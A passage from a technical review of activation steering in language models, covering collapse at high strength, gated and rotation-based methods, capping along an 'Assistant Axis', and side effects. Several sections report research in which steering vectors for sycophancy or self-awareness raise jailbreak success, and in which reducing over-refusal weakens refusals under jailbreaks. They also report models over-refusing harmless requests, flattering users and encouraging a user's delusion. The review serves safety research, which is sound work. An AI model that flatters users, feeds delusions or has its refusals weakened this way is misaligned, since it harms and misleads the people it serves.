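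*Improving Activation Steering* (2026) reports that coherence fell from turn to turn in steered conversations, even when individual answers looked good. Coherence stayed stable with prompting over the same conversations, so their length alone does not explain the decline.

The timing of steering also matters. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* reports that steering only the early tokens of a response reduced collapse and kept the intended effect. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found that steering at constant strength made text repetitive, and that letting the strength decay during the response reduced the repetition. Both results fit the idea that damage builds up from token to token, but they don't prove it, because less steering in total would do less damage even if each token's damage were independent.

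Build-up is not inevitable either. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to steer models away from the subject of a question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, although the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. Such explicit recoveries are too rare to rely on.

### Clamping a feature far above its maximum

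Clamping a feature to a value $c$ far above its natural range is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector along its direction $d_f$, so the large-strength limit applies, and the output comes to depend on $d_f$ alone as $c$ grows. This fits the nonsense that Templeton and colleagues saw when they clamped features to around 100 times their maximum, which included a single token repeated indefinitely. It also fits the strings of "E" in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, the open reproduction of their demonstration.

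The rest of the theory applies only partly to SAE features. It guarantees that target words gain probability only when $v$ is the difference between mean activations in contexts with and without the concept. An SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, so clamping a feature can concentrate probability on words that have little to do with its label. For example, clamping the input feature for "primary" made Gemma repeat "school".

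The explanation based on unnatural activations fits clamping especially well. A value of ten times the recorded maximum is far outside anything in the SAE's training data, and clamping also creates an unnatural pattern by raising one feature without the related ones. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues on 500 features, moving the activations back towards natural ones improved the text, which directly supports this explanation.

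Clamping changes build-up slightly, because it adds less when attention to earlier steered tokens has already raised the feature. But it doesn't stop other features from drifting as the steered text accumulates.

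## Can the damage be reduced without training?

The damage can be partly reduced without training. Supporters of steering argue that much of it comes from adding one fixed vector to every token of every response, and that a better rule for applying the same vector would do less harm. The evidence is best for rules that leave more of the model's activations unchanged, and mixed for rules that keep an activation's length constant. Researchers mostly compare these rules with plain addition, which is a weak baseline, since no activation method in SteerScope beat the main prompting method on both efficacy and side effects.

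### Rotating the activation

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) proposes rotating an activation instead of adding a vector to it. The paper argues that an activation's direction matters more than its length, because layers normalise their input.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, turn each activation part of the way towards the steering direction. Let $\hat h$ be the activation rescaled to length 1, $\mu$ the steering direction, also of length 1, and $\theta$ the angle between them. For a fraction $t$ between 0 and 1, the new activation is

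$$h' = \|h\| \left( \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat h + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu \right)$$

At $t = 0$ nothing changes, and at $t = 1$ the activation points exactly along $\mu$. The table compares rotating halfway with adding a vector of length 10, when the steering direction is (1, 0).

| Activation | Length, angle | After adding (10, 0) | Length, angle | After rotating halfway | Length, angle |
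|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10, 53° | (16, 8) | 17.9, 27° | (8.9, 4.5) | 10, 27° |
| (−6, 8) | 10, 127° | (4, 8) | 8.9, 63° | (4.5, 8.9) | 10, 63° |
| (12, 16) | 20, 53° | (22, 16) | 27.2, 36° | (17.9, 8.9) | 20, 27° |

For the two activations of length 10, both methods give results that point in the same direction and differ only in length. Addition turns the longer activation less, while rotation halves the angle regardless of length.

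You and colleagues also let $t$ vary between tokens. They compute a score $\delta = -\tanh(\kappa\, \mu \cdot \hat h)$, which is close to −1 if the activation points strongly along the steering direction and close to 1 if it points the opposite way. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score changes. If $\delta$ is at or below a threshold $\beta$, they leave the token alone. Otherwise they set

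$$t = \alpha\, \frac{\delta - \beta}{1 - \beta}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a token with $\delta = 0.65$ turns halfway, and one with $\delta = 0.2$ doesn't turn.

The method is training-free, since it needs only a difference of means and a search for good settings. These are the results on TruthfulQA, as percentages:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, true and informative | Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B, true and informative |
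|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 42.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 67.8 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

Rotation scored better on both measures, although You et al. tuned each method separately and did not match them for efficacy. But keeping the length constant doesn't prevent breakdown. On Llama 3.1 8B with $\beta = -0.05$, which lets the method act on many more tokens, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of true answers from 59% to 97% but cut the share of informative ones from 92% to 12%. On Qwen2.5 with $\beta = 0.3$, answer quality stayed stable even at $\alpha = 1$, while rotation without a threshold seriously damaged it when $\alpha$ exceeded 0.6. Leaving some tokens unchanged therefore seems to protect text quality more than keeping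 the length constant does.

Independent tests of rotation disagree. Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with addition when both turned activations to the same angle, which is close to a comparison at equal efficacy. At moderate strength, rotation had the largest effect on the target tasks. At high strength, it reduced MMLU accuracy more than addition did and had the higher perplexity described in the previous section. They did not test rotation with a threshold like the one You and colleagues use. In a safety experiment, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that rotation protected against harmful prompts better than a matched additive edit.

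Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, rotate only part of each activation. They choose a plane that contains the steering direction, turn the part of the activation that lies in the plane by an angle $\varphi$, and leave the rest unchanged. If that part has coordinates $(a, b)$, it becomes

$$(a\cos\varphi - b\sin\varphi,\; a\sin\varphi + b\cos\varphi)$$

Dang and Ngo steer only at layers where the average activations with and without the behaviour have dot products of opposite sign with the steering direction. In eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, perplexity stayed below their limit at all 36 angles they tried. Angular Steering, which acts on every layer, often exceeded the limit, especially in the smaller models. They also report almost no capability loss, but on benchmarks of only 100 questions each. They tested only one behaviour, refusal, and ran the benchmarks at each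 method's most effective angle, so the methods were not compared at equal effectiveness.

Dang and Ngo attribute Angular Steering's failures to changes in the activation's length, but the formula they give for the method keeps that length constant. It replaces the part of the activation in the steering plane with a vector of the same length at a fixed angle. For example, if that part is (6, 8) and the angle is 0, the result is (10, 0), and both have length 10. The formula does remove the differences in angle between tokens. The improvement in *Selective Steering* therefore probably comes from keeping those differences, or from the choice of layers.

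### Steering only on matching inputs

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a method called CAST, which is meant to stop a refusal vector from blocking harmless requests as well. It uses a second vector, $c$, for the kind of prompt that should trigger steering, and edits activations by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, v$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and $c$ passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and can then add $v$ at every later token. In the earlier malware example, the company could compute $c$ from requests to write malware, so that requests to explain it would ideally not trigger a refusal. CAST needs no training, but its results depend heavily on the layer, the threshold and the other settings.

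*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) applied CAST and a variant, K-CAST, to judging whether arguments are valid. The condition vector detects validity and sets the sign of $\alpha$. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, K-CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 points and did much better than CAST. This result independently supports conditional steering, but the condition detects validity, which is also what the model has to judge, so part of the gain may come from reading the answer out of the activations.

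*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando, Suau and colleagues, 2025) replaces the on-off gate with a number between 0 and 1, so the edit grows with the strength of the unwanted behaviour. A trained probe produces that number, so DSAS is not entirely training-free. Other gates, such as those in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), need even more training.

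Conditional methods do well on capability tests partly because the tests rarely trigger steering. A chemistry question or a Wikipedia sentence seldom resembles a toxic prompt, so the model processes it with almost no steering. This benefits ordinary users, but the tests give little information about the quality of responses when steering is triggered. In CAST, those responses receive the same vector at full strength.

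### Steering only some dimensions

Even with a gate, steering normally changes every number in an activation. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, propose changing at most 100 numbers in the whole model. Their method, AUSteer, works on single dimensions of the attention or feed-forward activations:

1. For each dimension, find the share of contrasting pairs in which its value is higher in the good example ($r^{+}$) and the share in which it is lower ($r^{-}$).
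2. Rank all dimensions by the larger of the two shares and keep the top ones.
3. Multiply each chosen value by $1 + \alpha r^{+}$ if the value is usually higher in good examples, and by $1 - \alpha r^{-}$ otherwise.

Suppose a dimension is higher in the good example in 80% of pairs and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The multiplier is then 1.4, so a value of 3 becomes 4.2. But a value of −1 becomes −1.4, which moves it in the wrong direction, so the rule works better for some dimensions than others.

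On Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy over five reasoning and mathematics tasks was 78.2% without steering, 81.1% with Contrastive Activation Addition and 84.0% with AUSteer on the feed-forward layers. Choosing AUSteer's dimensions at random instead of by rank gave 79.1%, so the ranking helped. Adding a fixed amount to the chosen dimensions gave 82.1%, so scaling them worked better, despite the problem with signs.

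AUSteer is training-free, but these scores are for the tasks that Feng and colleagues were steering towards, so they are evidence of higher efficacy but not of less damage elsewhere. The most direct evidence on text quality is a human rating out of 5. AUSteer beat the SADI method by 0.1 or 0.2 points on each of three models, but on Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.1 points below STA, a method that uses SAE features.

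Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, measure the damage more directly. Their method adds two gates for each dimension:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

Here $g$ is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and each entry of the two masks, $m^{\text{sep}}$ and $m^{\text{post}}$, is 0 or 1.

The separability gate $m^{\text{sep}}$ keeps a dimension only if its values reliably distinguish wanted examples from unwanted ones. Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep the dimension if this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

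The posterior gate $m^{\text{post}}$ models a dimension's values in each set as a bell curve. It steers the dimension only if its value at the current token fits the curve for the unwanted set better. For example, if a dimension averages 4 in toxic text and 1 in harmless text, with the same spread in both, the gate steers it when its value is above 2.5.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods at a fixed limit on damage. For each method, they report the lowest toxicity it reached at any strength that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the probability of correct MMLU answers by at most 3%.

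| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic continuations, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with both dimension gates | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with both dimension gates | 0.48% | 2.32% |

This is a fairer comparison than most, and the gates helped in every case. Most of the gain came from the posterior gate, which outperformed the separability gate in seven of eight settings. Neither gate needs training, but the best result, 0.48%, also depends on the probe in DSAS. The method's developers produced this evidence, using two small models. Perplexity and MMLU use ordinary text, so they don't test whether the model still writes well when the gates open.

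### Setting a different strength for each token

One way to adapt the strength to the context, as the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommends, is to limit how far steering can shift the model's output. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering:

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{p_\alpha(z)}$$

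The divergence $D$ is 0 if steering changes nothing. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several strengths and keeps the largest for which $D$ stays below a limit. In the three-token example from the previous section, $D$ is 0.06 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.27 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.15 at $\alpha = 2$. With a limit of 0.1, the method would choose 0.5 from these three. It requires no training but some extra computation, because the later layers have to run again for each strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead derives a bound on the divergence and scales the vector to stay within it.

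KL divergence counts wanted and unwanted changes alike, so a strict limit on it also blocks the intended behaviour. *SteerCheck* (2026) avoids this by measuring the divergence only on neutral prompts. It adjusts the strength of each steering direction until this divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11, then compares the directions' effects on behaviour. Matching methods this way would make many of the comparisons above more informative.

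Another approach sets the steering strength according to the activation, but researchers disagree on how. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when the activation already matches the desired behaviour, and weakens or stops steering on prompts unlike the examples used to build the vector. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) allows a larger rotation when the feature is already strongly present, to avoid disturbing unrelated tokens. It makes sense to steer matching tokens less when adding a behaviour and more when removing one.

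### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Capping changes an activation only if it falls outside a chosen range. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) use it to keep chat models in their default helpful-assistant character. They compute a direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average activation during role-play from the average during ordinary answers. Models drifted towards the role-play end of this axis in emotional conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness, and were more likely to answer harmful questions when they were near that end.

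If $v$ is the axis, with length 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 4$, an activation of (1, 8) becomes (4, 8), while (6, 8) stays the same. Adding (3, 0) would also correct the first activation, but would change the second to (9, 8). Clamping the first component to 4 would reduce the second activation to (4, 8).

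Lu and colleagues recorded activations from 912,000 responses, some in the default character and some in other roles. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values along the axis, which is roughly the average for ordinary assistant responses, so the cap probably raises many ordinary activations slightly as well as correcting unusual ones. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

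The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character. It did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, the uncapped Qwen model encouraged a user's delusion that they had awakened it, while the capped model gave measured answers.

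This is the most promising result for training-free control in large models. It would probably be a little weaker on new tests, because Lu and colleagues used these same evaluations to choose the layers and threshold from many combinations. They also added up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They mainly compare capping with the unsteered model, which doesn't show whether capping does less damage than an added vector that prevents as many harmful responses.

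Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found independent evidence that the axis affects safety. Across nine languages, adding the vector cut harmful answers to one role-play jailbreak from 51% to 23% in Qwen3 32B. They did not measure capability loss. In English, the model's average default activation was above the cap's threshold, so the cap would not change it. The average was below the threshold in all 30 other languages tested, and furthest below in languages with little text online. A cap calibrated in English would therefore edit ordinary answers in those languages, although they did not test whether this makes the answers worse.

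### Choosing the strength in two steps

Whichever rule an operator uses, someone still has to set its overall strength. A sensible procedure is to find where the output starts to break down, and then look for the strongest effect on behaviour below that point:

1. Increase the strength in each direction separately and have the model write full-length answers. Stop when coherence falls below a chosen level or too many answers repeat themselves or fail to end.
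2. Among the remaining strengths, pick the one with the largest effect on behaviour that also meets a limit on capability loss, using tasks that matter for the intended use.

Heyman and Vandeputte automate the search for the steering strength that gives a target level of coherence. They start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10 and test the middle. If coherence is above the target, they continue with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. About ten tests narrow the range to a width of 0.01. They then compare how strongly the model expresses the trait under each method at that coherence. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as strength rises, so it can find the wrong strength if coherence dips and recovers.

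*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) avoids that assumption by checking every tested strength between the ends of the range against a 1% limit. It also chooses the layer and the strengths together, because the layer that looks best on average may not have a single range of strengths that works for every subject.

Operators sometimes want a weaker setting than the strongest one available. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a story between calm and stormy writing. It discards settings with an average coherence score of 2.5 or less, then keeps eight of the rest, spread evenly from calm to storm, so that the steering strength can change with the story.

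The operator should then test the chosen setting on new prompts, since many of the settings that Raj selected failed when retested.

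## Does the intervention change only what it aims at?

Steering usually changes more than the behaviour it targets. In the widest test so far, steering one behaviour measurably changed between 22 and 33 others on average, depending on the model. Most of those changes were small, and many were harmless. But steering towards a trait unrelated to safety can make a model much easier to jailbreak.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

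Five months after the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how precise this kind of control was. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political views from their dictionary of 34 million and added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They measured social bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice test designed to elicit stereotyped answers, and political views with questions on abortion and immigration.

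Steering any of the 29 features did little harm to general ability at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Within it, many features had the expected effect. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and doing the same with a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47 points.

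Other effects were harder to predict. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9 points. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10%, though an operator might hope from the label that it would lower the score. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although discussions of age bias don't necessarily activate it.

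Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, had broad effects that an operator might welcome. Turning up either one tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on the test. The neutrality feature may have lowered accuracy slightly.

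Anthropic concludes that the texts that activate a feature don't determine what the feature does when someone turns it up. Arad and colleagues later addressed this gap by separating input features from output features. The gap also matters for precision, because a feature's label doesn't list the other things the feature will change.

The individual numbers are less reliable than this general point. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, and measuring 29 features on many kinds of bias gives hundreds of results, so a few surprising ones could be noise. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have added side effects.

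### Sixty-seven behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures spillover much more systematically, using difference-of-means vectors on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Between 47 and 52 of its 67 behaviours had a vector that reliably changed them as intended. The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent. The models answered 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to angry customer messages, and a judge model rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

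Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The significant effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale, and the largest were over a point. In a small control test, random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in general.

Many of the side effects reflected a single pattern, running from short answers to elaborate ones, which accounted for about 64% of the variation. For instance, a vector for taking initiative also produced more examples and explanation. An operator may not mind that. However, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern from the data.

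Steering two behaviours could also affect each other in opposite directions. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where two behaviours each had a significant effect on the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

The ratings come from a single judge model. A second judge gave very similar scores, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the study's standard for only four behaviours. The evidence is therefore stronger for the overall amount of spillover than for any particular effect.

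### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five training-free methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias or to comply with harmful requests, and measured what else changed. If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on test $d$ and $y_d'$ is the steered score, their measure of side effects over $n$ other tests is

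$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

If three other scores change by 0, 3 and −12 points, the root mean square change is about 7.1 points. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes extra weight.

On average, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging users to keep talking, and in moral and political judgement. Testing only reasoning would therefore have missed most of the damage. A later version of *SteeringSafety* reports that steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 21% to the right or 19% to the left, depending on the model.

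Steering only on matching inputs usually reduced these side effects but did not remove them. When Siu and colleagues used this conditional steering to make Llama 3.1 8B contradict its source material less often, the model also became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests how vectors for other traits affect refusals. It applies Contrastive Activation Addition to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gives them 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreak prompts. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the success rate of these requests by less than 15 percentage points. With one, the change often exceeded 30 points, and it ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase.

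Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally weakened refusals, which makes sense because both traits make a model more agreeable. Steering towards self-awareness also weakened them, which is harder to explain. On Qwen2.5 14B, the self-awareness vector raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak. Vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights strengthened refusals, but the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

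### How overlap moves a second behaviour

The study attributes this to overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If a vector for some other trait points partly along the refusal direction, adding it also pushes the model towards refusing, and if it points partly the opposite way, towards complying.

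Cosine similarity measures the overlap, and for two directions of length 1 it is simply their dot product. Let the direction for a trait be $a = (1, 0)$ and the refusal direction be $r = (0.3, 0.954)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.3. Adding $10a$ to an activation moves it 10 units along $a$ and

$$10\,a \cdot r = 3$$

units along $r$. With a cosine of −0.3, the same push would move the activation 3 units away from refusal. A cosine of 0.3 is large for unrelated directions, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

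An operator can remove the overlap by subtracting the part of $a$ that lies along $r$:

$$a - (a \cdot r)\,r = (1, 0) - 0.3\,(0.3, 0.954) \approx (0.91, -0.286)$$

Adding ten times this vector moves the activation 9.1 units along $a$ and none along $r$. In theory, this avoids the side effect entirely and reduces the intended push by only 9%.

In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how much the vector changed jailbreak success. In the smallest model, it explained 2%. These figures come from the kind of jailbreak that gave the clearest results, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. Removing the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction reduced the change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model.

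### Why overlap predicts only part of the effect

A vector at right angles to $r$ can still affect refusal, for two reasons. First, refusal involves more than one direction. Second, later layers transform the added vector, so a vector with no component along $r$ at layer 15 can cause them to produce a component along $r$. The example above describes only the layer where the operator adds the vector.

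Overlap between two steering vectors also can't explain side effects that depend on which vector is applied. The cosine similarity between the vectors for thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty is the same in either order, but steering towards one behaviour strengthened the other, while steering towards the other weakened the first. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

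That study also found no sign that vectors closer to the refusal direction made models refuse more. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B. In the first, overlap explained 85% of the variation in jailbreak success, but in the second, its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was −0.11. The second study used 46 vectors from a much wider range of behaviours and measured refusals of borderline requests without jailbreaks. A strong negative overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a reason to worry about a vector, but a low overlap doesn't show that the vector is safe.

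Li and Kasneci, who also worked on the jailbreak study, have since used gradient descent to find a better direction to remove (*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, 2026). Their training objective rewards refusing harmful requests and limits both the loss of the intended effect and any rise in refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded.

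| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

It therefore seems possible to remove much of the damage to safety while keeping the intended effect, at least for the three traits tested. But the correction has to be learned, so an operator who uses it no longer avoids training.

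### Predicting side effects before steering

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* proposes a forecast that needs only ordinary, unsteered text. The researchers fit a matrix $W$ that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also train a probe $r_B$ that recognises behaviour $B$ at the later layer. If $v_A$ is the steering vector for behaviour $A$, the forecast effect of steering $A$ on $B$ is

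$$(W v_A) \cdot r_B$$

The forecast for the reverse case uses $v_B$ and $r_A$, so it can have a different sign. The method needs about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered responses per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones.

The forecast got the direction of change right in 68% to 78% of cases among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of cases among its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The forecast was better than cosine similarity at ranking all of a vector's side effects, but its average correlation with the measured ranking was only 0.27 to 0.39.

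The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour it affected than on which behaviour the researchers steered. Anyone steering a model could therefore keep a list of easily disturbed behaviours and test those first. The forecast is too weak to replace testing, since the top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of the largest effects.

### When ordinary tests look safe

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), used five kinds of steering to reduce this over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests, so they included such refusals among the examples they wanted the model to follow.

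The table shows their results for difference of means. Compliance is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered. The safety scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no harmful responses.

| Model | Compliance | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
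| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

MMLU, GSM8K and fluency also mostly held steady, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in every model with every method. An operator who ran only the usual tests would have missed this drop and concluded that steering had fixed over-refusal with little loss elsewhere.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one, so a vector that pushes harmless-looking activations towards compliance would do the same to disguised harmful requests. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Two of the five methods learned their vectors by gradient descent and had the same problem, so training a vector doesn't make it precise if the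 objective leaves out the behaviour that needs protecting.

### Is the effect specific to the direction?

A vector can also be imprecise by improving the intended score for the wrong reason. *SteerCheck* tests a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, using facts about which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In two models, each scored in two ways, the vector improved answers in all four cases when the user was wrong, but made them worse in three when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models disagree more in general, which would have looked like a success if the test had included only mistaken users.

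The usual check is to compare a steering vector with random ones. *SteerCheck* does this for sycophancy on Qwen3 14B with 960 alternative directions, adjusting the strength of each so that all disturb neutral text equally. The table groups the alternatives by their average cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector.

| Cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
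| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, because vectors pointing the opposite way had the opposite effect. But a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect, when overlap alone would suggest 30%. Part of the gap may come from adjusting the strengths, since directions that disturb the model less get a larger push. Directions at right angles to the steering vector also reduced sycophancy somewhat, so part of the measured effect doesn't depend on targeting the concept. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

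A vector can therefore beat random directions even if other vectors also work, or work better. Vectors computed from examples with shuffled labels give a stricter comparison, but a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. This supports the earlier explanation for why shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat in Raj's controls. A single random vector is also a poor control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one changed the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at high strengths.

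Specificity also varies between models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a vector for a target task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the target vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, three of the other vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, more than the target vector's 0.54.

For multiple-choice tests, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends applying the steering vector to tasks that the unsteered model already gets right at least 95% of the time. If accuracy drops sharply, the vector is probably just pushing the model towards one answer label. The operator can also compare the vector's effect with the effect of raising that label's logit directly.

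### Prompting and fine-tuning spill over too

In a preliminary comparison on abortion and immigration questions, Anthropic found that prompting was about as precise as steering with features. O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result with Phi-3 Mini, where using a safety prompt and clamping the refusal feature to 10 each added about one percentage point of mistaken refusals for every point of correct ones.

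Fine-tuning also has well-documented side effects, including emergent misalignment. Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make models more toxic and less fair, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make them more sycophantic.

SteerScope, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, comes closest to measuring every method on the same behaviours, but its targets are topics rather than dispositions such as flattery or caution. The studies that measure how changing one disposition affects many others tested only steering, so it is unknown whether prompting a model to be thorough has fewer side effects than using a thoroughness vector.

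## On which inputs, behaviours and models does it work?

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. In one widely used set of tests, steering shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on about a third of prompts. An operator therefore needs to know whether a vector works on each prompt similar to those used to create it, whether it still works when the prompts change, and whether the method works on other models. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

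### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early studies of steering reported only averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse the effect on each prompt. They computed Contrastive Activation Addition vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a single trait or opinion, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the logit gap, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to the logit gap as a function of $\alpha$ and called its slope the steerability. If the gap rises from 1 to 3 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the steerability is 2. A prompt with a negative slope is "anti-steerable", because adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

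Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, and for several of them almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable. The answer labels accounted for part of this variation. Tan and colleagues balanced their examples between A and B, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than for the other. The vector for accepting correction worked better when the target answer was B, and the one for self-awareness worked better when it was A.

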